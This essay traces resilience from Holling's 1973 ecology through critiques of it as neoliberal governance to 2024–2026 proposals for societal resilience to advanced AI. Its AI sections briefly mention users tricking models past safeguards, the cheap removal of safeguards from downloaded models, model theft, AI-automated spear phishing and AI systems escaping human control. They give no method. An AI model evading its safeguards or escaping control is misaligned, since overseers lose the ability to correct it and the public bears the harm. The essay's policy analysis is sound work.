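# The critique of resilience as neoliberal governance, and whether it applies to AI resilience agendas

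## How resilience moved from ecology into government, 1973 to 2012

Resilience is the capacity of a system, community or person to absorb a shock, recover and adapt. The idea's path into government began with an ecologist's 1973 paper about fish, insects and forests. In the 2000s governments, central banks and aid agencies began using the word in their work on floods, terrorism, financial crashes and climate change. In the 2010s the political theorists David Chandler, Brad Evans and Julian Reid criticised resilience policies, arguing that they abandon efforts to prevent danger and leave people to cope with it. Since 2024 researchers, scientific panels and companies have proposed making society resilient to advanced artificial intelligence, mainly by preparing institutions, infrastructure and the public for capabilities that will spread. Whether the earlier criticism applies to these proposals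 depends on what the critics objected to.

### Stability and resilience in a forest

In *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (1973), the Canadian ecologist C. S. Holling distinguished two properties that other ecologists had treated as one. He defined stability as the ability of a system to return to an equilibrium after a temporary disturbance. The faster it returns and the less it fluctuates, the more stable it is. He defined resilience as the ability to absorb change while maintaining the relationships among populations, even if their numbers change. Constancy is the right goal for an engineer designing a machine for a narrow range of predictable conditions, but Holling thought survival mattered more in a system that often faces unexpected ones.

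The best example came from the spruce-fir forests of eastern Canada. The spruce budworm, an insect that attacks balsam fir, had broken out six times since the early 1700s and was very rare in between. An outbreak needs mature stands of fir and a run of unusually dry years. When the two coincide, predators can no longer control the budworm, and it kills so much fir that its own population collapses. Fir crowds the spruce and birch between outbreaks and would eventually exclude them without the budworm, but they gain ground during each outbreak. These violent population swings preserve the forest's mixture of species, so Holling called the forest highly unstable and enormously resilient.

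Holling pictured a system's changing state as a path around the inside of a bowl with a slice cut out of one side. The path spirals down to the equilibrium at the bottom unless it swings high enough to cross the gap, in which case a population goes extinct. Measures of stability describe the slopes around the bottom, while measures of resilience describe how large the safe region is and how far the lowest point of the gap lies above the equilibrium.

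Holling's practical target was maximum sustained yield, the rule that managers of fisheries and forests should take the largest harvest they expect nature to replace each year. Trying to hold the harvest steady can shrink the safe region even while the stock looks healthy, until a rare shock destroys a stock that would once have absorbed it. Before 1930, fleets on the Great Lakes took large catches of sturgeon, herring and whitefish over long periods, and then the populations dropped suddenly. None showed any sign of recovering when the fishing eased. Holling concluded that managers should keep options open, preserve variety and start from "the recognition of our ignorance", since they can build systems that absorb future events without predicting those events precisely.

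In this form the idea was a restraint on people who exploited a resource. It also left open who or what bears the losses that allow the whole to persist. The budworm forest survives because its mature firs die in great numbers. That is no objection to the forest, but there would be a serious objection to a town that survived through the deaths of many of its residents.

### The terms of the critique

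Critics of resilience describe what happened next in terms of neoliberalism, by which they mean a way of governing that relies on markets and individual choice and narrows what the state provides. The privatisation of public infrastructure in the United States in the 1990s is an example. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology, mostly critics have used the label, and they have used it as a reproach, so calling a policy neoliberal does not by itself show what is wrong with it.

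Governmentality is the French philosopher Michel Foucault's term for governing people by shaping how they conduct themselves, as well as by command. In 2004 the UK government sent a booklet called *Preparing for Emergencies* to all 25 million households in the country, in a campaign that cost £8 million according to The Independent. The booklet's central advice was to go in, stay in and tune in. Through this advice, officials hoped to shape in advance what people would choose to do.

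Responsibilisation means making individuals or communities answerable for risks that a state or company previously handled or caused. A council does this if it stops maintaining a flood wall and tells the owners of riverside houses to buy their own barriers. Critics tend to find responsibilisation alongside efforts to shape people's conduct, but a government can shape conduct without shifting responsibility. For example, a public health service can campaign against smoking and still treat patients who go on smoking.

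### What Holling shared with Hayek

How did an idea about budworm reach the International Monetary Fund and the US Department of Homeland Security? Walker and Cooper (2011), in *Genealogies of resilience*, gave an answer that runs through the Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek. (They call the return to equilibrium "engineering resilience" and Holling's own concept "ecological resilience"; in 1973 Holling's words were simply stability and resilience.)

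Hayek had argued in 1945 that freely moving prices collect the knowledge scattered among millions of buyers and sellers, which no central planner could do. In his 1974 Nobel lecture in economics, he extended this into a general doctrine about knowledge. He described a market as a complex system, like a living thing, whose course no authority can predict in detail, much less control, and he warned that governments that try to manage a crisis risk causing a longer one. In later writings, he presented the market as an order that evolved much as species do, and in a 1978 passage he even treated the "resilience" of a social order as proof that its rules work.

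Like Holling, Hayek rejected models built around equilibrium, doubted that experts could predict a complex system, and distrusted managers who claimed to have one under control. But their purposes were very different. Holling feared that industry would exhaust the ecosystems it harvested, while Hayek used his Nobel lecture to attack *The Limits to Growth*, a report which warned that economic growth would outrun the planet's capacity to renew itself.

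Walker and Cooper argue that resilience theory later moved closer to neoliberal thought. In the 1990s Holling and other ecologists founded the Resilience Alliance, a consortium that applied the concept to societies and economies. Its members described forests, capitalism and government agencies as passing through the same repeating cycle of growth, conservation, collapse and reorganisation, and Holling proposed that each system stores up a kind of "capital" that sets its future options. If collapse is a normal phase of every system, a financial crisis can seem as natural as a forest fire. Walker and Cooper acknowledge that Holling never cited Hayek, but they argue that Hayek's philosophy had already made policymakers receptive to resilience, which spread through its "intuitive ideological fit" with neoliberal ideas.

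This is good evidence of an affinity but weaker evidence of a cause, because the argument rests on finding the same ideas in two bodies of work. A better-documented line of descent runs from Holling to energy policy. Limn's *The Pre-History of Resilience in Ecological Research* records that Amory and L. Hunter Lovins, whose book *Brittle Power* called for a "design science of resilience", credited Holling by name. Walker and Cooper themselves trace the first use of the concept in American security policy to the Lovinses' 1981 proposal for a decentralised energy grid, published by the environmental group Friends of the Earth. A plan to rebuild the grid so that it fails less badly does not require householders to fend for themselves.

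### Crises carry the word into policy

The attacks of 11 September 2001 made resilience part of American security planning. The Department of Homeland Security issued a first national strategy in 2002 and a revised one in 2007, after Hurricane Katrina. In the revision, officials wrote that the country must accept "a certain level of risk as a permanent condition". Walker and Cooper take this to mean that endless adaptation had replaced prevention. The sentence doesn't go that far. Its drafters conceded that complete protection was impossible "despite our best efforts", and a government can admit this while still trying to stop the next attack. Walker and Cooper's account of New Orleans is more troubling. They write that the department treated the disaster as an opportunity to remake the city, and that the rebuilding shut out poor African-American residents.

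The financial crisis of 2007–08 had a similar effect on central bankers. Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, compared the collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers with the SARS epidemic and described both as examples of a complex, adaptive network under stress. He thought the banks' stress tests were too mild and wanted scenarios extreme enough to cover events nobody expected. Nout Wellink, who chaired the Basel Committee, the international body for bank supervision, wanted new rules to limit the risk building up across the whole financial system.

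Hayek had reasoned that because prediction is limited, regulators who cannot foresee a failure should stand back. The bankers Haldane and Wellink shared his premise but concluded that regulators should regulate differently. Walker and Cooper accept that complexity theory no longer served here as an argument against regulation, which limits what their genealogy can prove. If the same premise can lead to either deregulation or new rules for banks, then finding it in a resilience policy does not make the policy neoliberal, and one has to look at what the policy calls for, and from whom.

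Britain began planning for civil emergencies before September 2001, in response to fuel shortages and the foot-and-mouth epidemic among farm animals, as Brassett and Vaughan-Williams (2015) point out in *Security and the Performative Politics of Resilience*. Parliament passed the Civil Contingencies Act in 2004. In 2008 the government adopted a definition of community resilience as communities and individuals using local resources and expertise to help themselves, in a way that complements the emergency services. Officials repeated this definition in the Civil Contingencies Secretariat's *Community Resilience Stakeholder Consultation Outputs* (2009).

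In March 2011 the UK Cabinet Office built on that definition in its *Strategic National Framework on Community Resilience*, which invited individuals and communities to "prepare themselves" for emergencies. Each community was to decide which hazards mattered most to it, and a local "champion" would persuade neighbours to join in. In *Community resilience, Transition, and why government thinking needs both* (2011), Rob Hopkins was astonished that there was no dedicated funding. Hopkins, a founder of the Transition movement for local self-reliance, was sympathetic to the framework, which cites the movement with approval. But he also noted that the official table of risks to which communities were pointed omitted climate change, volatile energy prices, fiscal crises and economic inequality. The table covered hazards that households could prepare for, such as floods, but left out dangers that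 arise from economic policy. *Lets Get Ready Liverpool* (2011), a local booklet, advised residents, among other things, to keep enough basic provisions at home for at least three days.

The government had consulted on drafts in 2010, and its reply, the Cabinet Office's *Community Resilience Programme* (2011), complicates the picture of a state pushing duties onto an unwilling public. Most respondents who commented on the framework wanted more emphasis on individual resilience. But of the 83 responses, 72.3 per cent came from practitioner organisations and 8.4 per cent from individuals, so they were not representative of the public. A few people asked why residents should plan for emergencies when their taxes already paid professionals to do it. Officials replied that the information was there for anyone who wanted it and that there was "no requirement to undertake this work". They also tied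 the programme to the Big Society, the new coalition government's plan to hand more public tasks to volunteers and local groups. They intended to ask insurers about ways to reward households that prepared.

This was partly responsibilisation. The government expanded what it hoped households would do, offered them no dedicated money for it and decided against measuring the results nationally, so it had little means of learning whether poorer places could manage. But it transferred no legal duty to the public, and local responders kept their duty to warn and inform people. In its 2010 National Security Strategy, it also promised both to make predictable risks less likely and to build resilience against their effects. The definition of community resilience predated the coalition and its spending cuts, so austerity cannot have been its origin, though it may well have been part of its appeal.

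### How talk of systems becomes advice to individuals

In *Resilience as embedded neoliberalism*, Jonathan Joseph (2013) examined a range of policy documents and argued that although resilience is in theory about how systems operate, in practice it is closer to a form of governance that stresses individual responsibility and adaptability. On this reading, resilience is neoliberal because of how officials use the concept, whatever its scientific origins.

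The British framework shows how the focus of resilience moved from systems to individuals and their households. It defines resilience as the capacity of "an individual, community or system" to adapt while keeping an acceptable level of function, structure and identity. This wording is close to Holling's, but it covers people as well as systems such as power grids. The framework leaves each community to choose which hazards to prepare for, and provides no budget for changing the larger systems on which the community depends. That leaves only the community's members to improve, and the framework accordingly states that "resilient communities consist of resilient individuals", meaning people who have taken steps to protect their own homes and families.

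Holling's ecology does not support that last step. The budworm forest's resilience comes from the relations among fir, spruce, birch, insect and predator, not from the hardiness of individual trees. Similarly, a town where every household has three days of food is still vulnerable if its hospital has no spare generator. Joseph therefore had reason to look outside ecology for the source of the individualism, and attributed it to the neoliberal practice of mobilising people to manage their own risks. *Governing Through Failure and Denial* (Joseph 2016) later extended the argument to international interventions, where past failures become grounds for shifting still more responsibility onto the governed.

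Joseph's criticism is often grouped with Walker and Cooper's, but the two do not apply to all the same policies. Walker and Cooper object to a way of thinking that treats crises as natural, and their objection could apply to a programme that strengthens banks or power grids and asks nothing of the public. Joseph's objection applies to such a programme only if individuals end up doing the work. Joseph called the main target of the criticism the Anglo-Saxon understanding of resilience, and accepted that the term's meaning varies with the place and the level of government. Applying the criticism therefore requires evidence about each policy.

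## The critique by Chandler, Evans and Reid, and the replies, 2012 to 2025

Joseph objected that resilience policies leave coping to individuals. In the same years, Chandler, Evans and Reid went further, arguing that these policies change what citizens can expect of a government and eventually what kind of people citizens become. Scholars who then studied particular policies have answered some of these claims well but barely answered others.

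### Security as a task for society

Chandler (2013), in *Resilience and the autotelic subject*, argued that under resilience policies, officials still describe their work as preventive but aim to prevent the disruption that follows a disaster rather than the disaster itself. How much disruption follows depends on how well people cope, so policy must improve citizens' capacity to cope. Society then replaces the state as the provider of security. Chandler concluded that governments were shedding a responsibility that liberal theory had assigned to them, and called the change "deliberalizing".

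A government can respond to flooding by raising the river wall, or it can try to change how residents behave, for example by teaching them to carry their furniture upstairs. If it takes the second approach, then when the town floods it can ask whether residents followed its advice. Chandler traced the thinking behind this second approach to Hayek and to the British sociologist Anthony Giddens, whose "autotelic" person treats risk as a challenge to grow through.

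The critique's conclusion also depends on governments doing less as citizens do more. Otherwise, what citizens do might simply add to what governments already do. Pospisil and Gruber (2016), in *The Concept of Resilience between State Security and Sovereign Security*, looked for such a retreat in Britain's security strategies and emergency plans. They found a bureaucracy that divided essential services into eleven sectors under named ministries, with the Treasury responsible for finance and the energy department for electricity, gas and oil. For infrastructure, planners broke resilience down into resistance (physical protection), reliability (continued operation), redundancy (spare capacity), and response and recovery. Only the last had much to do with people. Redundancy also fits poorly with the idea of a neoliberal state that puts cost first, because a backup system earns nothing most of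 the time.

On this evidence the state had neither withdrawn nor taken control of its citizens' inner lives. Pospisil and Gruber remarked that the resilient subject, the endlessly adapting person critics expected to find in these documents, was "surprisingly hidden". But they overstated the point when they wrote that British policy does not rely on enabling communities, households or individuals. The Cabinet Office tried to do this in its 2011 framework, which included local champions and expressed the hope that people would prepare their own homes. Pospisil and Gruber's finding holds for policy on power stations and hospitals, but less well for policy on households.

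They also found a transfer to private companies that Chandler's argument leaves out. These companies run most of Britain's utilities, telecommunications and transport, and the government wanted them to pay for spare capacity. It pursued this through Local Resilience Forums, partnerships with no legal standing of their own, and relied on the companies' goodwill. The main legal duties stayed with public bodies such as the police, fire services and councils. The public could not easily check the results, since the government kept the detailed sector plans secret and published only a summary. Residents might reasonably worry more about this arrangement than about leaflets advising them to store tinned food, because a water company is free to decide against building a second pumping station.

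### Beyond neoliberalism

Chandler's *Beyond neoliberalism* (2014) then revised the diagnosis. Older liberal governments believed they could identify the causes of a problem and act on them from above. Neoliberals such as Hayek doubted that officials could ever know enough to do this and turned to markets instead. In resilience thinking, as Chandler reconstructs it, nobody can predict how a complex society will behave, because its behaviour emerges from the interaction of its parts. Government therefore works "backwards" (quoted in Pospisil and Gruber), starting from the problem instead of from a goal that people have chosen together. Officials study how people already respond to it, adjust their policies and look again.

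Chandler's book *Resilience: The Governance of Complexity*, from the same year, applies the idea to individual citizens. As Finkenbusch (2022) summarises the argument in *Resilience as the Policing of Critique*, if everyone is inside the system, nobody has a position from which to redesign it, and people can only work on themselves. Problems that critics once attributed to economic structures are treated instead as unethical choices by consumers. Low pay in a clothing factory, for instance, becomes a reason to shop more carefully.

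This separated Chandler from critics who were otherwise allies. Joseph regards resilience as a continuation or modification of neoliberal government. He thinks the talk of complexity is mostly rhetoric that hides a definite state plan to make people behave as prudent market actors, and that critics can expose this plan. Chandler thinks there is no such plan to expose. In *Resilience beyond neoliberalism*, Mavelli (2019) described the two positions as polarised.

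Finkenbusch adds a difficulty for both sides. Social critics usually show that official knowledge is partial and leaves people out, but officials who already admit that their knowledge is partial can accept the criticism and add the missing perspective to the next programme. Drawing on the French sociologist Luc Boltanski, Finkenbusch proposes starting with the complaints of the people affected and having social scientists connect them into a general explanation that those people can act on together.

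Pospisil and Gruber found busy ministries, which is evidence against the charge that government has withdrawn. But their finding is compatible with Chandler's 2014 claim, since a government can be very active while only adjusting to events. Pospisil and Gruber even think that the strategies' talk of uncertainty supports Chandler. His account fits the prefaces of these documents better than it fits the planning, however. British officials assess the main national risks every year, and in 2015 they named widespread electricity failure, coastal flooding and pandemic influenza. Officials who can name a hazard, estimate how likely it is and order a generator are not dealing with something unknowable.

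### The resilient subject

Evans, who studies political violence, and Reid, a professor of international relations, examined the kind of person that resilience policy assumes and tries to produce. In *Dangerously exposed*, Evans and Reid (2013) took security to mean freedom from danger, or at least the belief that one could become free of it. Advocates of resilience, they argued, present dangers as permanent and outside human control, so nobody can be secure. They also present exposure to danger as necessary and good, because living things develop by absorbing shocks. A person who accepts both ideas will stop hoping for security and keep adapting. For Evans and Reid, however, politics is the capacity to transform the conditions that make people suffer, and someone who only adapts to the world cannot conceive of changing it. They concluded that resilience forces people to abandon politics,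 and called it nihilism.

In their book *Resilient Life* (2014), Evans and Reid called resilience a "neo-liberal deceit" that turns catastrophes into lessons and makes survival the only purpose of a human life. According to a review by Frauts (2017), they accused policymakers of placing the burden of crises on the world's poor through development programmes that train poor people to be flexible and self-sufficient. Evans and Reid also wrote of a "lethal principle" by which the badly adapted perish so that life in general can carry on. Something similar happens to the mature firs in Holling's forest. Evans and Reid accepted that the connection between life and danger has some validity in biology, but objected to policymakers applying it to people.

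Reid described the everyday effect of resilience thinking to a journalist, Haug, in *Julian Reid on the Rise of Resilience*. He accepted that it is good to learn from bad experiences. He saw harm in assuming that people are responsible for whatever happens to them, because they then search themselves for mistakes and come to see their anger at others as unhealthy. He did not accuse governments of inventing the idea to pacify the public, and thought it had many roots.

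The weak step in this argument is the inference that people who accept danger give up politics. A tenant who buys a smoke alarm can still campaign for a stricter fire code, and may do so with more conviction after thinking about fires. Evans and Reid are right only if preparation weakens the demand for prevention, which is an empirical question whose answer may differ between programmes.

Some evidence counts against the critique. Frauts objected that Evans and Reid overlook how Black and Indigenous people have used resilience to survive oppressive regimes and to resist them. Krüger (2022), in *Visibilising the neglected*, cites the Vietnamese Catholic community of New Orleans, which was poor but well connected. After Hurricane Katrina, its members organised their own help and eventually won political recognition of their needs. Collier, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting ‘resilience’*,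 describe a Puerto Rican organisation, Comedores Sociales, that adopted the language of resilience after Hurricane Maria in 2017. It ran mutual aid projects as part of an openly anti-colonial politics.

Vulnerability can even give people a reason to act. Krüger draws on the American political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who argued that victims of an injustice know most about the harm it does and should take some part in challenging it. If she is right, Evans and Reid are wrong to treat being vulnerable and being political as opposites. The examples do not excuse the authorities, though. People in Puerto Rico turned to mutual aid amid what Collier and colleagues call profound failures of government, and their politics responded to being left alone. Reid's complaint about blame also still holds, because people can organise only if they believe that somebody else could have acted differently.

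### Where Chandler and Reid disagree

Chandler and Reid published *The Neoliberal Subject* in 2016. Collier and colleagues quote its first page, where Chandler and Reid call resilience a "key term of art" for neoliberal government. Both think resilience makes people work on themselves when they should be changing the world, but they differ over liberalism.

Chandler thinks liberal politics needs a distance between those who govern and those they govern, and another between people and the world they act upon, and that resilience erodes both. Reid thinks the problem is much older. In the interview with Haug, Reid said that liberal thinkers since the eighteenth century have assumed that human beings can do no more than survive, and that neoliberals changed little in this picture. Here Reid follows Foucault's lectures *The Birth of Biopolitics*. Chandler would therefore restore the liberal subject,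 while Evans and Reid look forward to the death of liberalism and to a "poetic" subject who can imagine other worlds with confidence. Reid's model is Justine in Lars von Trier's film *Melancholia*, who meets the end of the world calmly while her sister panics. Justine is an odd model for a critic of resignation, since nothing she does averts the end.

Finkenbusch objects that Chandler's liberal subject contradicts complexity theory, so advocates of resilience will not accept it. That may be so, but it does not make complexity theory true. Chandler's position also has a practical advantage, because critics can use it to distinguish between policies. For example, an inquiry can establish whether a ministry is still accountable for a dam that fails. A critique that faults liberalism as a whole would condemn both a public hospital and a leaflet about tinned food.

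### People whom the state had not protected

Critics who say that resilience shifts responsibility away from the state assume that the state once had that responsibility. Krüger examined this assumption in Germany, where officials treated disaster protection as the state's job and made little use of the concept of resilience. In 2016 and 2017, Krüger interviewed 24 disaster professionals and asked, in effect, which people the plans left out.

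People who receive care at home were missing. One municipality had prepared a gymnasium as an emergency shelter, believing disabled people could use it, but the gymnasium was in the basement and the building had only one lift. In 2005 a snowstorm cut off power to about 250,000 people around the city of Münster, some of them for four days. An official there told Krüger that the relief services largely did not know where people on ventilators in shared flats were living. Ventilator batteries start to fail after three or four hours. More than 3.3 million people in Germany receive care at home, and in a representative survey about a third of care recipients said they could not afford to stockpile food.

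Such people already had to look after themselves, Krüger argues, so a resilience policy could not shift that responsibility on to them. The people whom the state had been protecting have the most to lose from a shift. Krüger would therefore judge each shift by its effects. It marginalises people if officials give them a task but keep the power and money needed to do it. It could emancipate them if planners first asked what each person needs to get through a blackout, found out who relies on a ventilator, and then paid for the generators. Krüger takes four criteria from Young for deciding how much responsibility each party should carry: how much power they have over a situation, how far they benefit from it, how well they can organise others, and what interest they have in changing it.

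Krüger admits that the hopeful half of this argument is counterfactual, since there is no actual case in which resilience has had such an effect. Campaigners for disabled people could also demand the same lifts and generators without mentioning resilience. But the German evidence does show that critics cannot treat state responsibility as a safe baseline, because a state can accept full responsibility for protecting everyone and then plan only for the able-bodied. This leaves a narrower but stronger version of Joseph's objection, that responsibilisation is wrong when people lack the means to meet the responsibility they are given.

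### Active states and untouched causes

By the 2020s governments were spending and regulating heavily in the name of resilience. Collier and colleagues introduce a set of studies of this change. In the United States, federal and state governments invested in infrastructure that could withstand climate change, used trade and industrial policy to secure supply chains, and shored up the market for disaster insurance. Officials often presented these measures as remedies for the failures of neoliberalism. The Biden administration's Justice40 programme was meant to direct 40 per cent of certain federal funds to marginalised communities, and people argued over which communities qualified and whether the figure referred to money or benefits. Namibia's government invested in both oil and green hydrogen so that it would have something to sell whether or not the world gave up fossil fuels.

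These cases refute any definition of resilience as the retreat of the state. They also count against the claim that resilience depoliticises, since people fought openly over who should benefit. But Collier and colleagues chose their cases to illustrate a change, so the collection cannot show how common that change is. They also record a move in the opposite direction. In March 2025 President Trump ordered a National Resilience Strategy that was to explore ways of passing responsibility for preparedness to states and local governments. His administration also abolished Justice40. A month later it invoked resilience to justify intervening in world trade, through an investigation of mineral imports that could lead to tariffs.

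Public money does not determine who bears the losses either. South Africa's government has relieved the debts of Eskom, the national electricity company, and subsidised solar panels for households, which ease the power cuts in the short term. But as wealthier households rely more on their own panels and batteries, Eskom loses the revenue it needs to repair the ageing grid, which is poorer customers' only supply.

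One of Chandler's later arguments applies even to a generous state. In *Security through societal resilience* (2019), Chandler accepted that coping and recovering are reasonable aims when a shock comes from outside, but argued that they are much less reasonable when the system that is recovering also produces the shock, as with climate change. In such cases, programmes that strengthen vulnerable communities treat the effects and leave the causes alone, and they often put the burden of adapting on people who are already marginal. Chandler borrows an example from the anthropologist Michael Taussig, in which palm oil growers in Colombia planted a variety designed to withstand the insects that plague single-crop plantations. The new palm needs artificial pollination, so women go from tree to tree blowing pollen into the flowers through plastic tubes. Production continues but takes more labour,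 and the growers still plant a single crop.

This criticism is stronger when someone can act on the cause. Nobody can prevent an earthquake, so a city that reinforces its schools is not excusing anyone responsible for the danger. The palm growers, however, could plant something else. When someone profits from a danger and could reduce it, a resilience programme that requires nothing of them leaves other people to pay, even if the state covers part of the bill.

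## Researchers propose societal resilience to AI, 2024 to early 2026

The palm growers in Chandler's example could remove the danger by planting something else. AI developers can also reduce the dangers their models create, for instance by training a model to refuse to help with cyberattacks. The researchers who call for resilience to AI accept this, but they argue that such measures will prevent less of the harm as more people become able to build or download powerful models, and that the rest of society should prepare for the harm that remains. They disagree about how much effort should still go into controlling the models.

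### Adapting to capabilities that have spread

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues gave the fullest early statement of the proposal in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They separated upstream measures, which change what AI models can do or who can get them, from downstream measures, which change how users, institutions and infrastructure cope with AI. They called the downstream measures adaptation, which they defined as reducing the expected harm from a given spread of a given AI capability. Adaptation therefore means taking the capability and its spread as fixed and changing something else.

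Their main reason is that powerful models keep getting cheaper to train. By one estimate, the computing to train OpenAI's language model GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million. Two years later the company Mosaic advertised the same performance for a tenth as much, and by 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3 had. A regulator trying to control every model above a fixed level of ability would end up supervising small firms and eventually private citizens, which Bernardi and colleagues consider impractical and undesirable. Safeguards also fail, because users trick models into ignoring them, people with a copy of a model can often remove them cheaply, and thieves could steal a model. Even safeguards that work can block good uses, such as discussing virology with a student of infectious disease.

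Bernardi's team present adaptation as a complement to upstream measures, much as governments cut emissions and also prepare for the warming that still occurs. Chandler also used climate change, but to show how adapting can leave a cause untouched. In a blog post, *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi offered road safety as a precedent. Road deaths began to fall around 1970, even as the number of vehicles kept growing, thanks to speed limits, awareness campaigns, seatbelts, airbags and crumple zones. But manufacturers built the last three into the car, so the precedent supports working on both the product and its surroundings.

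### Who stops a fraudulent email

Adaptations can help people avoid a harmful use of AI by making it harder or more costly, defend against it so that it does less initial damage, or remedy the damage before it leads to something worse. Bernardi and colleagues illustrate all three with spear phishing, in which a criminal sends a particular person a message designed to trick them into giving up access to a computer system. In their example, the criminal uses AI to automate the messages, breaks into an arms manufacturer's systems and sells its secrets to a foreign state, which can then copy a weapon or exploit its weaknesses.

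To avoid the attack, the company makes its employees' names and contact details harder to find. To defend against it, the company trains its staff, installs tools that warn of suspicious emails, and limits the most sensitive information to very few people, who need a colleague's approval to see it. As a remedy, the company keeps false documents on its servers to mislead a thief. The government also gives employees with specialist know-how less reason to work for the foreign state, which may need that know-how to use the documents. The targeted company does almost all of this work. Its employees must be alert, but one employee's mistake should not be enough to expose the secrets.

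Bernardi's post considers a financial scam that could target anyone with an email account. Avoiding it would take visibly enforced laws and better ways of detecting misuse, which would be tasks for legislators, police and technology companies. To defend against it, email providers improve their spam filters and members of the public learn to be more suspicious. As a remedy, victims recover some or all of their money through insurance or compensation. Bernardi mostly writes about what "we" could do, so this division of tasks is only the most natural reading. The division matters most for the remedy, because potential victims pay for insurance through their premiums, while a compensation scheme could draw on taxpayers, banks or AI developers. Bernardi left the question of who is responsible for which parts of resilience to a later post.

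Since new risks keep appearing, Bernardi and colleagues also describe a three-step cycle in which society identifies and assesses a risk, does the same for possible responses, and then carries out suitable ones and measures whether they work. They define resilience as the capacity to run this cycle. For phishing, that would mean noticing that models have begun to write convincing messages, comparing better filters with staff training, and then checking whether fewer people fall for the messages.

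Developers hold much of the information needed for the first step, so the paper asks them to test models for dangerous capabilities before release, together with governments and outside experts, report their plans and the risks of deployment, and release models in stages so that others have time to adapt. It recommends that governments fund independent research on risks, set up incident reporting and, where necessary, outlaw harmful uses. It also says that governments, philanthropists and private entities should fund adaptation, but does not specify their shares.

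### Resilience or nonproliferation

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also discussed phishing, but used it to argue that the main defences against misuse have to be downstream of the model. A model cannot distinguish a persuasive email meant for marketing from one meant for fraud, because only the attacker knows the rest of the plan. Training it to refuse will either obstruct honest users or fail to stop dishonest ones. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather train users and strengthen email filters, browsers and operating systems, work that falls mostly to software companies.

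They prefer resilience to nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit who can build, obtain or use powerful AI. Examples are export controls on chips, licences for developers, and bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. They expect enforcement to fail or become oppressive, because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and the cost keeps falling. They also think successful enforcement would be dangerous. If only a few companies can build powerful models, many products will share the same model and its flaws, much as computers running Microsoft Windows were infected by the same worms in the 2000s. And a society that has relied on keeping AI scarce will be unprepared if someone leaks a model.

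Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience measures into four kinds. The first protects the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets. The second builds the capacity to respond, through research on AI risks, technical expertise in government, AI literacy, and transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems. The third is more specific and includes early warning systems, duties to report harmful incidents, protection for whistleblowers, and incentives for defenders to use AI. They expect these three kinds to help however AI develops. The fourth, which includes encouraging competition and open-weight releases, would help with ordinary AI but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They advise governments to pursue it cautiously and be ready to change course.

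Narayanan and Kapoor take their definition of resilience from Marchant and Stevens, who describe a system that absorbs shocks while retaining "essentially the same function, structure, feedbacks, and therefore identity". This is close to the formula in the Cabinet Office's 2011 framework. Narayanan and Kapoor add that people with a resilience mindset usually place control over AI at the lowest possible level, on a scale that runs from governments through developers to end users. This does not settle who should bear the losses. On losses, they favour stronger safety nets, compensation for people who lose out through automation, and taxes on AI companies to fund journalism and the arts. They also warn regulators against making model developers responsible for risks in particular uses that developers cannot foresee.

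Narayanan and Kapoor's case depends partly on having time, since they expect AI to transform the economy over decades. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that people had taken up AI faster than the personal computer, with at least 700 million using leading systems every week. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued that such counts mislead, because 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Their point is fair for offices and hospitals, but less reassuring about misuse, because criminal gangs have no procurement rules or safety regulators to slow them down.

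*Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), by Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, responded to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They wanted to keep dangerous models from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, guarding models against theft and building in safeguards. Toner accepted that a single AI-assisted attack could be catastrophic. But she argued that although the most advanced model costs more each year, the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a powerful laptop in a couple of years. If that level is enough for a terrorist, restrictions will work only for a while.

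Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide spread an adaptation buffer, when people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Her examples include helping critical infrastructure operators rework their security, screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and working towards a universal flu vaccine. She offers these as a sketch, since she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity. She sees useful work for state and local governments, companies and individuals, but does not say who should pay. She wants developers to run trials that show early whether a model helps people make biological weapons. She also supports a delay of months or years before anyone releases an open equivalent of the most advanced models, which is a limited form of nonproliferation.

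In a September 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit, Toner said that trying to prevent every problem leads towards authoritarian control, and that she saw more promise in decentralised experimentation and recovery from failure. This resembles Hayek's distrust of central planning. But Toner also named taxes and antitrust law as ways to disperse the power of AI companies, and she did not think spreading AI as widely as possible was the answer either.

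The buffer may be short. Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent benchmarks. Toner conceded that her approach could fail if AI advances very fast or if infrastructure operators cannot change in time. She also had little confidence that it would work against AI systems that escape human control. Companies have since taken up the idea of a buffer. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October 2026, calls it a "defender's window".

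### Measuring whether a country is ready

How well a country could use such an interval depends on its starting point. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to measure that starting point, because testing a model on its own reveals little about the harm it will do in a particular place. Two of the paper's four authors contributed while working at GitHub and Microsoft, and another works at the UK government's AI Security Institute.

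They measure three things. Vulnerability covers background conditions that make harm more likely or worse, such as poverty, poor public health or heavy reliance on digital services. Coping capacity covers what a country can use immediately after a shock, including emergency services and medical stockpiles. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term policies, from security standards for infrastructure to AI literacy and citizen preparedness.

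A government could use the results to decide what to strengthen, and a developer could use them to set safeguards for each country, with stricter refusals where cyber defences are weak. Gandhi and colleagues also suggest that a model with some ability to carry out cyberattacks may deserve less priority in a country that is resilient to them. Better public defences could therefore reduce what a developer has to do.

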